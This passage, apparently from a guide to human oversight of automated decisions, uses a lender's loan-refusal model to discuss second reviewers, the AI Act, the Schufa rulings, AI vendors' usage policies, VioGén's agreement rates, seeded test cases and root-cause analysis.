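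But the visible marks in the 2024 experiment were never wrong, so the experiment could not measure the main danger for the lender, which is that the first assessor persuades the second of a mistake. This danger is real in loan review, and hiding the first verdict adds little cost once the lender has decided to pay for two reviews. The simplest way is to return the file to the queue without the first assessor's name, notes or decision. Assessors would know that the lender reviews some files twice, but not which ones, so they would have less reason to rely on a colleague on any given file.

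### Recording each judgement under a name

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested another remedy, which was to have people expect feedback on their individual performance. People who monitored an automated system in pairs, and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and the pairs did better than individuals.

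The lender therefore needs to record each assessor's judgement and reason separately, rather than one joint decision with two signatures. Logging names may not be enough, because the participants in the experiment expected someone to review their work and tell them how they had done. Feedback need not involve punishment, which could make assessors afraid to override the model. The experiment was short, so it does not show whether people stay as careful after a year of monthly feedback.

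### Who decides when two assessors disagree

The 84% figure applies only if one assessor's catch is enough to stop a wrongful refusal. If both have to agree before the lender overrides the model, two independent assessors overturn only 36% of wrongful refusals (60% of 60%). But if either can override the model alone, every mistaken override also takes effect. In Cymek's first experiment in 2024, pairs raised an average of 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for individuals.

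Suppose again that 15 of the lender's 300 recommended refusals are wrong. Each assessor overturns 60% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 2% of the 285 correct ones. The table shows an average day under four rules, assuming that the assessors judge independently and that a third assessor who settles disagreements is right four times out of five.

| Rule | Wrongful refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions left |
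|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 9.0 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| Either of two can override | 12.6 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Both of two must agree to override | 5.4 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| A third assessor settles disagreements | 11.2 | 2.3 | 6.2 |

Letting either assessor override the model saves the most applicants from wrongful refusal, but it leaves more wrong decisions overall than a single assessor would. The lender might still prefer it if it considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a bad loan. Adding a third assessor to settle disagreements, about 18 a day, leaves the fewest wrong decisions. But if the third assessor did no better than a coin toss, the result would be the same as with one assessor, at more than twice the cost.

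The EDPS included several of these points in its 2026 checklist for EU institutions. It wants more than one person to independently oversee decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as those in disciplinary proceedings. It also wants a documented tie-breaking process, escalation to senior management where necessary, and a record of how often operators agree. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and does not bind private lenders. It does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, or who should break a tie.

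How the lender should resolve a disagreement between two assessors depends on what they disagree about. If they read different incomes from the same file, they need another payslip rather than a senior colleague's decision. If they agree on the facts but not on whether the applicant can repay, a third assessor named in that day's rota should decide and sign. The third assessor should see both sets of reasons without the names, so that seniority does not determine the outcome. If they disagree because the rules don't cover a job that started last month, the accountable owner should clarify the rule but leave the applicant's case to the assessors.

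The EDPS also wants an escalation procedure for cases where a person disagrees with a system's high-confidence output. This could catch careless overrides, but the lender should send the third assessor a sample of confirmations too, so that agreeing with the model is not the easier choice.

Few lenders could afford two reviews of every refusal. If this lender gave a second review only to the 30 files a day with the largest loans or the most contradictory evidence, at 16 minutes each, it would need eight more hours of review a day and two more assessors, plus time for settling disagreements. A second judgement is most likely to matter in those files. The lender should also include a few files chosen at random, because a first assessor may not notice that the evidence is contradictory.

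### The AI Act's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires a second person to check the results of one kind of high-risk system, those used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the settings where a false match does most harm. Like the other duties for high-risk systems of this kind, it will apply from December 2027.

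Because both people must agree before anyone acts, the rule protects people against false matches but not missed ones. If each reviewer confirmed one false match in ten, two independent reviewers would both confirm one in 100. Under an equivalent rule, the lender would refuse an applicant only if two assessors confirmed the model's refusal, so either assessor could override it. The Act does not require this for credit decisions.

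The word "separately" suggests two real checks, but the Act does not expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer. According to the preamble, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log can prove that two people clicked, but not that the second looked at the face. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people's tendency to defer to a system depends not only on the provider's design but also on motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls. A provider can design the software to require two logins, but only the deployer can give the second person enough time and a reason to disagree.

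### Stopping the system when everyone can

The lender's responsibility chart lets any assessor stop the model, and the EDPS wants operators to be able to do so without risk of reprisal. Bystander research suggests why this protection matters. Darley and Latané thought their participants hesitated partly because they feared overreacting and looking foolish, and an assessor who halts hundreds of decisions over a false alarm risks much more than embarrassment.

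The same research shows a weakness in giving the power to all 15 assessors. Each may notice a few odd income figures and assume that somebody else has already reported them. The participants in the seizure experiment could not find out what the others were doing, which made that assumption easier. The lender can reduce this uncertainty with a shared list of suspected faults, where everyone can see whether anyone has reported a problem and who is dealing with it. Verdicts on individual files should stay hidden.

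The lender can also name one assessor per shift who must decide, within an hour of a report, whether to stop the model. The other 14 could still stop it themselves. This combination is an inference from the bystander experiments and nobody has tested it in a lender's office, but it would take very little effort. If the named assessor decides to keep the model running, they should write down why, so that the next person who sees a strange income figure knows a colleague has looked into it and what they found.

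## Bought-in systems and outsourced reviewers

Suppose the lender replaces its own model with one it rents from a software company. The new screen shows a red score and the words "insufficient income", but it doesn't list the sources of income. The assessors want the list back and the lender's designers agree, but only the supplier can change the screen, and it plans no new version until next year.

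The lender is still the controller, so it is responsible for the refusals no matter who designed the screen. Some respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation asked whether an organisation can impose requirements on an outside developer or has to accept design choices that may limit meaningful human intervention. From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to build in the means of oversight, but it will not entitle every customer to the screen design it wants.

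The lender's designers should answer for choosing a product whose screen they could not change, even though they did not choose the red score. They may be able to work around the problem by having assessors read the file and record a provisional view in the lender's own software before opening the supplier's screen. If no workaround gives assessors the facts they need, the accountable owner should either reject the product, which is much easier before the lender has signed a five-year contract, or accept that its refusals are automated decisions.

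### The Schufa judgment

Some lenders buy only a score. Schufa, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the predictions to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after Schufa sent it negative information about her. She asked Schufa to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

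Banks referred rejected applicants to Schufa, and Schufa replied that it had supplied only a non-binding probability. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) calls this "organised irresponsibility".

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected Schufa's position. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On those facts, the score played a decisive role even if a bank employee handled the application afterwards.

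The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain the score but generally could not, because it did not know how Schufa had calculated it. Treating the score as a decision means Schufa itself needs one of the permitted grounds for automated decisions and has to provide the safeguards that go with it.

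The judgment makes the scorer answerable, but the lender is still responsible, as controller, for its own use of the score. The scorer's legal position also depends on how the lender's assessors, whom it does not employ and cannot watch, use the score. If they treat it as one piece of evidence among several, the scorer has only supplied information, but if they follow it almost automatically, the scorer has made a decision that the law prohibits in principle.

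Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, points out that nobody can apply this test without knowing how the recipient uses the score. The CJEU could apply it because it had a clear finding about what banks did with low scores. Suppose 200 of the lender's applicants in a month have a low score from an agency, and the assessors refuse 196 of them. That would look like "almost all cases" even if the assessors had found that most of the 196 could not afford the loan anyway. The lender can show that they found this only if it recorded what each assessor considered.

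The judgment also unsettled organisations that do their own scoring. In March 2024 the Dutch government's lawyers advised that using a risk profile to select a taxpayer for an extra check was probably an automated decision in itself. That October, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took the milder view that public bodies could use such profiles without a specific law if they met five conditions, including that consequences followed only after meaningful human intervention. Çapkurt finds parts of this advice hard to reconcile with Article 22.

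### How later rulings have applied it

The CJEU did not presume that Schufa scores generally determine what banks do. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* stresses that national courts have to examine the score's role case by case. This creates a practical problem for rejected applicants, because the bank holds the evidence of how it used the score.

Some German courts have made it easier for applicants to show that a score guided a lender's decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that a business that pays for scores lets them guide its decisions, unless the evidence shows otherwise. This seems a little generous to applicants, since a lender may pay for a score and still give it limited weight. But a lender that did so can prove it, while an applicant usually can't prove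 that the score guided the decision.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a narrower presumption on 21 October 2026, in four cases about how much Schufa must disclose. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Schufa had already given the claimants their scores, the estimated probabilities of payment and the types of data it had used. They wanted to know how the scoring worked. The court partly set aside rulings in their favour and sent the cases back to the appeal court in Dresden. The Federal Court held that people can demand a deeper explanation only if a score had real consequences for a contract. But if Schufa sends a business a score and the business turns the applicant down shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason.

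Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now examine the calculation only after it has harmed them. The presumption may still matter for later cases, although these cases concerned information that Schufa gave in 2023 about a scoring model it has been replacing, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. To rebut the presumption, a scorer would need evidence that something else led to the refusal, and the lender's own case records would be best.

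Austria has followed the CJEU too. Its highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), asks whether the profile decisively guided the third party's action. Datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in automated decisions without that person's consent.

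Other rulings concern what a scorer has to explain. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) discusses a CJEU judgment of 27 February 2025 about an Austrian woman whose phone company refused to extend her contract. The court required an intelligible account of how the scorer had used her data to reach its result. In the original Schufa dispute, the Wiesbaden court later found that Schufa had not properly explained which factors and weights produced a score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. A lender that buys scores should therefore find out before signing whether the scorer can give applicants this explanation.

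### What AI companies require of their customers

A lender can also build its tool on a general AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's models. It then has to follow the model developer's usage policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened or clarified their rules on high-stakes decisions in late 2026.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It covers AI recommendations to approve or deny a loan or set its terms, and credit scores that feed into such decisions. Before a customer acts on a recommendation, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it, "with the authority to change or modify it". The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The customer must also tell applicants that it used AI.

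Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited these requirements to outputs for consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy applies more broadly, to anyone who uses the company's products to make such a recommendation.

It waives human review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loans. If the lender used Claude to recommend approvals as well as refusals, a qualified person would have to review all 900 daily applications. At 16 minutes each, this would take 240 hours a day and require 40 assessors instead of 15.

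The policy also exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. An AI tool that summarizes 60 pages of bank statements for an assessor would probably be exempt, although an omission from its summary could decide the case.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include credit, employment, housing and insurance. "Actions" covers transactions and submissions as well as decisions, which matters if an AI agent can send a refusal itself. The policies do not define human review or require that the reviewer be able to change the result. They separately require a licensed professional to be involved in tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence by law.

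OpenAI also bans using its services to evaluate or classify people by "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", including profiling. It requires human review of automation in credit, so it apparently allows some use of its models in lending. A lender that wants to score applicants should ask OpenAI in writing which uses it permits.

### Do such clauses assign oversight or shift blame?

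The lender, unlike the AI company, can see how many files an assessor handles in a day and whether the payslips are in the file, so it makes sense for the lender to organise the review. A specific clause can also help a manager at the lender who wants more assessors. The manager can point out that the lender might otherwise lose access to the model, since both companies reserve the right to cut off customers who break their rules. Anthropic's requirements resemble the legal tests for meaningful intervention, so a lender that met them would have done some of the work the law already requires.

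But neither policy commits the company to provide what a reviewer needs, such as the model's error rate on loan applications. The company's monitoring is also unlikely to reveal a token review. It may show that the lender asked for a recommendation, but not whether the assessor opened the payslip before accepting the recommendation. OpenAI's wording is loose enough that a lender could claim to comply even if the assessor did nothing more than click to accept.

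Under Anthropic's policy, this reviewer also "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the resulting advice or decision. At the lender, this could be an assessor with too many files and a screen that hides the sources of income. Read literally, the clause would make that assessor answer for errors caused by the model, the supplier and the lender's designers. The lender should not copy this sentence into its assessors' job descriptions. It can assign the review to assessors and make its accountable owner answer for the conditions in which they do it.

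Vendors can also use the terms to present their products as safe. In a June 2026 reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed its prohibition on automating high-stakes decisions without appropriate human review among its restrictions on commercial users. Whether the prohibition protects anyone depends on what customers do. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, similarly make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, "including where human review is appropriate".

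A clause assigns oversight properly if the company that imposes it also gives customers the means to carry it out and has some way of checking whether they do. Anthropic's policy at least specifies what kind of person must do the review and what power that person must have. On their own, though, both policies do more to shift blame to customers than to help them catch errors.

### Content moderation in seconds

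Social media companies have long outsourced the assessors' work. The platform writes the rules and designs the queue, software or users flag posts, and a contractor employs many of the people who decide what stays up. Time magazine reported in 2022 that Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, wanted its Facebook moderators to average about 50 seconds per item. At that pace, a moderator would decide about 430 cases in six hours, compared with about 22 for an assessor at the lender.

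A reviewer may recognise nudity in seconds but need longer to work out whether a post in a regional dialect is a threat or a joke. Facebook said in 2018 that it set no quota of posts and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed. Reviewers employed by a contractor could still face a quota, because a contractor that has promised a certain volume may turn its client's estimate of the workload into a target for its staff.

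Accuracy targets do not necessarily solve the problem. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook wanted moderators at a Phoenix site run by the contractor Cognizant to be right 95% of the time. Auditors decided which answer was right, and a moderator who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason still lost points. Moderators in such a system may score higher by guessing what the auditor will think than by judging the post themselves.

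Pay can add to the pressure. In April 2025 the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on contracted moderators in Ghana working on Meta content. Their base wage was about £64 a month, and performance bonuses could be worth more than that. Such reports cover particular sites and rely on workers willing to talk, so they cannot show how long a typical review takes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number and training of their moderators and the accuracy of their automated tools, but not the time moderators spend on each decision.

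Platforms have also disputed whether they can be sued over the treatment of contractors' staff. When moderators in Nairobi sued Meta as well as the contractors, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the cases to go ahead, but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the moderators' treatment.

The lender could easily create the same incentives. Suppose it pays a contractor €8 per file. The contractor earns €180 in six hours if an assessor spends 16 minutes on each file, and €360 if the assessor spends eight. The lender would notice only that the faster pace shortened the queue.

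### What the contract should secure

The lender cannot give orders to a supplier's engineers or a contractor's assessors as it can to its own staff, so the contract has to secure what they need to provide. It should include:

- The model's error rates for people like the lender's applicants, with wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals listed separately. If the supplier says only that the model is right 95% of the time, the lender can expect 45 wrong recommendations among 900, but won't know whether five or 40 of them are wrongful refusals.
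- An override that takes effect before the refusal goes out and lets assessors correct wrong data. If the button merely sends the supplier a request, the assessor has no power to change the result.
- Notice of changes to the model, its data sources or the screen, perhaps 30 days ahead, with the option of keeping the old version in the meantime. Otherwise the lender's trial results may describe a system it no longer uses.
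- Logs of the data, model version, output and assessor's action in each case, which the lender can keep when the contract ends. The lender may have to prove what happened long after it has changed supplier.
- A right to test the system with old and deliberately altered files. Standard terms can leave this in doubt. OpenAI, for instance, bans "unsolicited safety testing" but permits evaluation and benchmarking, so a lender would be wise to get written permission.
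- For contracted assessors, a minimum average review time and the same training as the lender's own staff would get. A contractor that earns more from faster reviews has little reason to provide either.

The lender should pay the contractor by the hour for its assessors' work. This removes the reward for rushing, but it may reward slowness, and an assessor can still leave a file open without reading it. Payment should continue while the model is switched off, because a contractor that loses income whenever its staff stop the system will discourage them from stopping it, even if the lender's responsibility chart allows them to. Assessors should also be able to report suspicious patterns directly to the lender's designers, because the contractor may not want to annoy its client by passing the reports on.

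The ICO expects organisations that outsource human review to check that it happens at the right stage and follows their instructions. It also wants the provider and the deployer to have separate review processes, so a lender using a bought-in system can't rely on the supplier's assurance that the supplier's own staff check the outputs. The GDPR refers to human intervention "on the part of the controller", which does not expressly require the reviewer to be an employee. However, a contractor's assessor can hardly act for the lender without the power to change the lender's decision.

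A small lender may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. It could negotiate jointly with other lenders, or choose a simpler product from a supplier that will accept its terms. It can also ask the supplier to reimburse any compensation it pays because of a faulty model, but the applicant can still claim from the lender. If the supplier will not provide a working override or usable logs, the lender should not use the system to recommend refusals.

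## Monitoring both roles and tracing an error to its source

After a month, the lender's log shows that its assessors confirmed 95% of the refusals the model recommended. This could convince the head of lending that the model works and a sceptical board member that nobody checks its recommendations. People in Spain have drawn both conclusions from the same percentage for a system that helps decide how much police protection a woman gets.

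### VioGén and the 95%

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 for cases in which a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. A police officer investigates the report and answers questions about, for example, weapons, jealousy and earlier threats. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines the compulsory protection measures, from occasional phone calls to a permanent guard. VioGén had more than 109,000 active cases in September 2026, according to *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026).

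At the end of an assessment, the software prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the result. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018), in the ministry book *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, put agreement at about 95%, citing research from 2014. They mention the figure while explaining that the estimate does not rest on a machine alone, since officers who have investigated a case can correct it. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the algorithm auditor Eticas treats the same figure as a sign that officers delegate their judgement to the software. Officials still put agreement at about 95% in 2024, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star.

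The figure supports neither conclusion, because the log doesn't capture every disagreement. Officers can raise the risk level but not lower it. Eticas described this rule in 2022, and Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current police protocol, retains it. An officer who thinks a level is too high therefore has to leave it, and this is logged as agreement. Under the current protocol, officers can also redo the first form for up to 72 hours as they learn more, and only the last version stays on record. An officer who doubts a low score may find another witness, redo the form and then agree with a higher score. A good assessor should do this, but the log shows no override.

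What happened to the women afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. By the ministry's figures, 8% of women at the lowest risk level and 14% at the next one reported being harmed again. The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were later killed and found that 55 had been at one of these two levels. But according to Eticas' audit, between 87% and 94% of active cases were at those levels from 2015 to 2021. If the score carried no information about risk, roughly 85 to 92 of the 98 women would have been at those levels. The comparison is rough, because the judicial reports cover a longer period, but it suggests that the score carries some information and that it still left most of these women with the least protection. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, or involved a different partner.

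To find out whether the officers' review helps, the ministry would have to know what officers would have decided without the score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher whom the Times interviewed, recommends that people state their decision before they see the AI's. The government instead removed the "no risk" level and required officers to enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). These changes may well improve the score, but they do not show the ministry how carefully officers check it.

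### The override rate

Using assumed numbers, the lender can do the calculation that the Spanish figures do not allow. With the error rates already assumed for a single assessor, the model is wrong in 5% of the 300 refusals it recommends each day, and assessors catch 60% of these errors. They correct nine wrongful refusals a day and miss six, which adds up to 120 missed in a month of 20 working days. They also mistakenly overturn some correct refusals, so in total they override the model about 15 times a day and agree with 95% of its recommended refusals.

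Two very different teams would produce the same agreement rate.

| Team | Overrides a day | Wrongful refusals caught | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and makes none | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| The lender's assessors | 14.7 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Overrides 5% of files at random | 15 | 0.75 | 14.25 |

The override rate is more informative at the extremes. An assessor sees about 20 recommended refusals a day, or 100 a week. If the lender's figures are right, an ordinary assessor has less than a 1% chance of going a whole week without an override. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on oversight of AI in software development, concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. That conclusion is too strong for a single day, when an ordinary assessor has roughly a one in three chance of overriding nothing. It also assumes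 that the errors are visible in the file. But after a week without overrides, the assessors' manager should look at some of the files.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate does not prove quality. Even among the lender's assessors, who do more good than harm, 39% of overrides are mistakes. The lender therefore has to read the reasons for the overrides, which the ICO wants organisations to log.

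A change in the override rate can be a useful warning. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on automated decisions when the pandemic increased their workload. If the lender's override rate fell from 5% to 2% in a month when two assessors were ill, time pressure would be a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in the model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) suggests using the rate as a starting point for investigation.

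### Time per case

The lender planned 16 minutes per file and can check in its log whether assessors get that long. An average can hide rushed reviews. An assessor who spends two minutes on each of 11 files and 30 minutes on each of another 11 averages 16, but two minutes is too short to read a payslip, a contract and three months of bank statements. The lender should look at the shortest reviews, and at whether reviews get shorter towards the end of a shift.

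Review time is better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was careful. If the log shows that an assessor confirmed a refusal after 40 seconds without opening a document, the assessor did not review the case. But a 16-minute review may include a phone call, and the people who worked after a robot in the circuit-board experiment missed more defects even though they spent a normal amount of time on each image. Some decisions can also be made quickly without carelessness, such as refusing an applicant who is 17.

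### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases can measure how often assessors catch errors, which the override rate and review time can't. The AP calls this method mystery shopping. The EDPS recommends using it regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond each time.

Suppose the lender places 40 seeded cases in the queue over a month and its assessors catch 24, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points, using the approximation 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a catch rate *p* and *n* cases. A slightly more accurate method gives a range of 45% to 74%. If real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones, the assessors save between seven and 11 of the 15 people a day. To narrow the margin to five points, the lender would need about 370 cases, which would take nine months at this pace.

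A small test can still work as an alarm if the lender decides beforehand when to act. A lender that set its threshold after seeing the result would be tempted to choose one it had already met. Suppose the lender investigates whenever assessors catch fewer than 20 of the 40. If the true rate is still 60%, chance will trigger a false alarm in about 7% of months. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the rule will detect the fall in about 87% of months. The ICO expects organisations to record details such as the sample size, target accuracy and tolerance in advance.

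The same test gives almost no information about individual assessors. Suppose each of the 15 gets three seeded cases and has a 60% chance of catching each error. An assessor then has a 6.4% chance of missing all three, and the chance that at least one of the 15 does so is about 63%. A manager who disciplined anyone with three misses would punish somebody for bad luck in most months.

If every seeded file contained an error, an assessor who overrode everything would get a perfect score, so the lender should also count how often assessors overturn files in which it knows the model is right. The errors should be about facts, such as a misread payslip. Otherwise there is no agreed answer, and it is hard to tell whether an overseer who accepted the output was biased towards the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring system that selects 30% of women and 40% of men.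 With ten women and ten men, the difference is one person. The paper notes that the percentages suggest unfairness, but that the overseer or a supervisor often has to judge whether the output really is unfair.

The test must not harm real applicants. The lender should invent applicants rather than plant errors in real files, and block the test files from producing letters, entries at credit agencies or training data for the model. Someone also has to answer the phone if an assessor calls an invented applicant to ask for a payslip. Reviewing 40 extra files takes almost 11 hours a month. The lender's 15 assessors can just about fit this in, but if they couldn't, real applicants would wait longer. Assessors may also start to suspect that a strange but genuine file is a test, so the lender should tell them to treat every file as real.

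### Decisions made without the model

If an assessor misses a seeded error, the model's recommendation may have misled them, or they may lack the skill or evidence to find the error. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define over-reliance as trusting AI advice when one would have made a better decision alone. They argue that organisations should adopt "reliance drills" as standard practice to test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. By their definition, a missed error is over-reliance only if the assessor would have caught it without the advice.

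The lender can test this by giving the same files to some assessors with the model's recommendation and to others without it. If 60% of assessors catch the errors with the recommendation and 80% catch them without it, the recommendation is probably doing harm. If the figure is 60% in both groups, hiding the recommendation would achieve nothing, and the lender should look at the assessors' training and at what is in the file.

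Decisions that assessors make without the model also show whether they are losing their skill. But assessors can see that the model is missing, so they know the task is unusual and may try harder.

The lender also has evidence from normal work, because its assessors record a provisional view before they see the recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes among its indicators the share of decisions with such a record and the rate of disagreement. Suppose assessors first leaned towards approval in 200 files that the model recommended refusing, then changed their minds in 150 of them. An auditor could read those 150 files to see how often the assessors were right to change their minds. VioGén asks officers whether they agree with a score they have already seen, which cannot produce such a record.

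### Audits and complaints

In an audit, an experienced person reviews a sample of finished cases and decides them again. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and wants samples to include different types of outcome. Auditing 10% of the lender's recommended refusals would mean 30 files a day, or eight hours of work, which is more than one full-time assessor can do. Like a second assessor, and for the same reasons, the auditor should not see the original decision or the model's recommendation.

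An audit can reveal errors that nobody thought to include in the seeded cases. The lender's assessors confirm about 285 refusals a day, including six errors (2.1%) that they miss. A daily sample of 30 confirmed refusals would contain no errors on 53% of days, so one clean audit is weak evidence that the assessors are missing nothing. A month's sample of 600 files would contain about 13 errors, enough to show a pattern. An auditor with only the same faulty bank data as the assessor would still miss second incomes, so some audits have to include new evidence, such as a call to the applicant.

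Complaints are useful because they come from people who know facts the lender doesn't. One complaint revealed the missing second incomes. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of quality. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that people may not complain because they don't know the procedure or fear it will count against them. It recommends also tracking processing times, accepted corrections and whether the same problem recurs. If 5% of the 120 people wrongly refused each month complained, the lender would get six complaints. A clearer refusal letter might double that number even if the lender made no more errors. Two complaints with the same cause should therefore concern the lender more than the total.

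### Measures for designers

All these measures cover only assessors, so an organisation that relied on them alone would find most of its faults in assessors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. One check it suggests is whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. At the lender, the independent checker could look up which applicants in last month's overrides received a refusal letter anyway. Even one such letter would point to a fault in the process, since the assessor's correct decision had no effect.

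The checker can also count the files marked "not reviewed" and the days the designers take to answer a pattern report, and compare the hours of review the queue needs with the hours available. Under the protocol of Spain's Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, officers who can't provide all the compulsory protection measures in a case must tell those who can assign more people, and record this in VioGén. The case file then shows that there was a shortage, so it doesn't look like an officer's neglect. The protocol also makes one senior official, the head of a ministry directorate, responsible for how the system works.

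Other faults appear only in the totals. The lender's model normally recommends refusing 300 of 900 applications a day, and that number may vary by 28 in either direction by chance alone. The average over 20 working days should vary by only about six, so a rise in that average from 300 to 330 would mean that something had changed, either in the applicants or in the data. A chart of this average, and of average recorded income, could have revealed the missing second incomes within weeks, but no assessor could have drawn it from their own files.

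### Design fault or individual fault

The lender's assessors missed 16 of the 40 seeded errors. Suppose that 12 of the 16 involved a document the screen does not show, such as a rental contract in a separate archive, and that eight different assessors missed them. This suggests a design fault only if assessors missed errors involving such a document more often than other errors, so the lender also has to check how many of the 24 errors they caught involved one. If 30 of the 40 seeded errors did, 12 of the 16 missed errors is the same share, which is what one would expect if the screen made no difference.

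Suppose instead that only 14 of the 40 cases depended on the document. Assessors would then have missed 12 of these 14 errors (86%) but only four of the other 26 (15%). Eight people are unlikely to have independently become careless about the same document, so the design is at fault. The lender can confirm this by adding the document to the screen and repeating the test. If assessors then missed 15% of all errors, they would catch about 34 of 40.

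Gaube and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists several reasons why overseers may fail to notice a warning sign, including poorly designed interfaces and too little time, attention, motivation or training. Each produces a different pattern in the lender's figures. Misses in the last hour of the shift suggest fatigue or workload, while misses among recent recruits suggest a problem with training.

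If most of the misses come from one assessor, the lender should first check whether this is bad luck. It could give that assessor and several colleagues the same ten new seeded files. If the colleagues catch eight on average and the assessor catches three, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone with an 80% catch rate would catch three or fewer less than once in 1,000 tests.

The manager then has to look at the assessor's work and circumstances. The assessor may not be opening documents, which the manager can check in the log. Or they may work evenings, when the archive is offline, or get the self-employed applicants with the thickest files, or have a manager who complains about every override. In those cases someone else has to fix the problem, even though the figures single out the assessor. If the assessor had the same files, time and support as their colleagues and did not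 use them, the manager should treat it as a problem with the assessor's work.

### After someone has been harmed

When an error has harmed a real applicant, the lender should first correct that applicant's case. Someone with the complete file decides the application again, corrects any report to a credit agency and tells the applicant what went wrong. The lender also has to look for others affected by the same error, since the first complaint about second incomes turned out to concern several hundred people. The lender can do all of this before it knows who was at fault.

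The lender should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs the system. This includes the model version, the data it used, the screen as the assessor saw it, the rota, the daily targets and the emails about the design. A well-meaning designer who fixes the screen immediately may destroy the only proof that the assessor could not have seen the error. Because the case log will survive anyway, careless preservation tends to lose the evidence about designers while leaving the evidence against assessors.

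The lender can then look for causes. Under the heading "Failures trigger systemic reviews, not scapegoating", the EDPS recommends a protocol for root-cause analysis, a step-by-step search for the underlying causes of a failure. A common method is to keep asking why. For the missing second incomes, the lender can trace the low income figure to the supplier's new file format, then to the lack of monthly comparisons, and finally to its own failure to revisit the duties it had assigned for the launch.

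This method can give the false impression that every error has one root. Investigators should also ask why the assessor did not catch the error, and if the answer is that the assessor did not check, they should ask why not. In this case, the screen showed a total without its sources. Either a monthly comparison or a better screen might have prevented the harm, so the lender should fix both.

The death of Lobna Hemid, one of the women in the Times investigation, shows that an accepted score can have several explanations. In January 2022, police near Madrid accepted VioGén's low risk level for her, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The Star reports that Hemid was tired during the police interview and wanted to go home, that neighbours said nobody had interviewed them, and that in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims. A second interview, a rule about interviewing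 witnesses and more staff would each address a different cause. Police have not released the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which cause mattered most.

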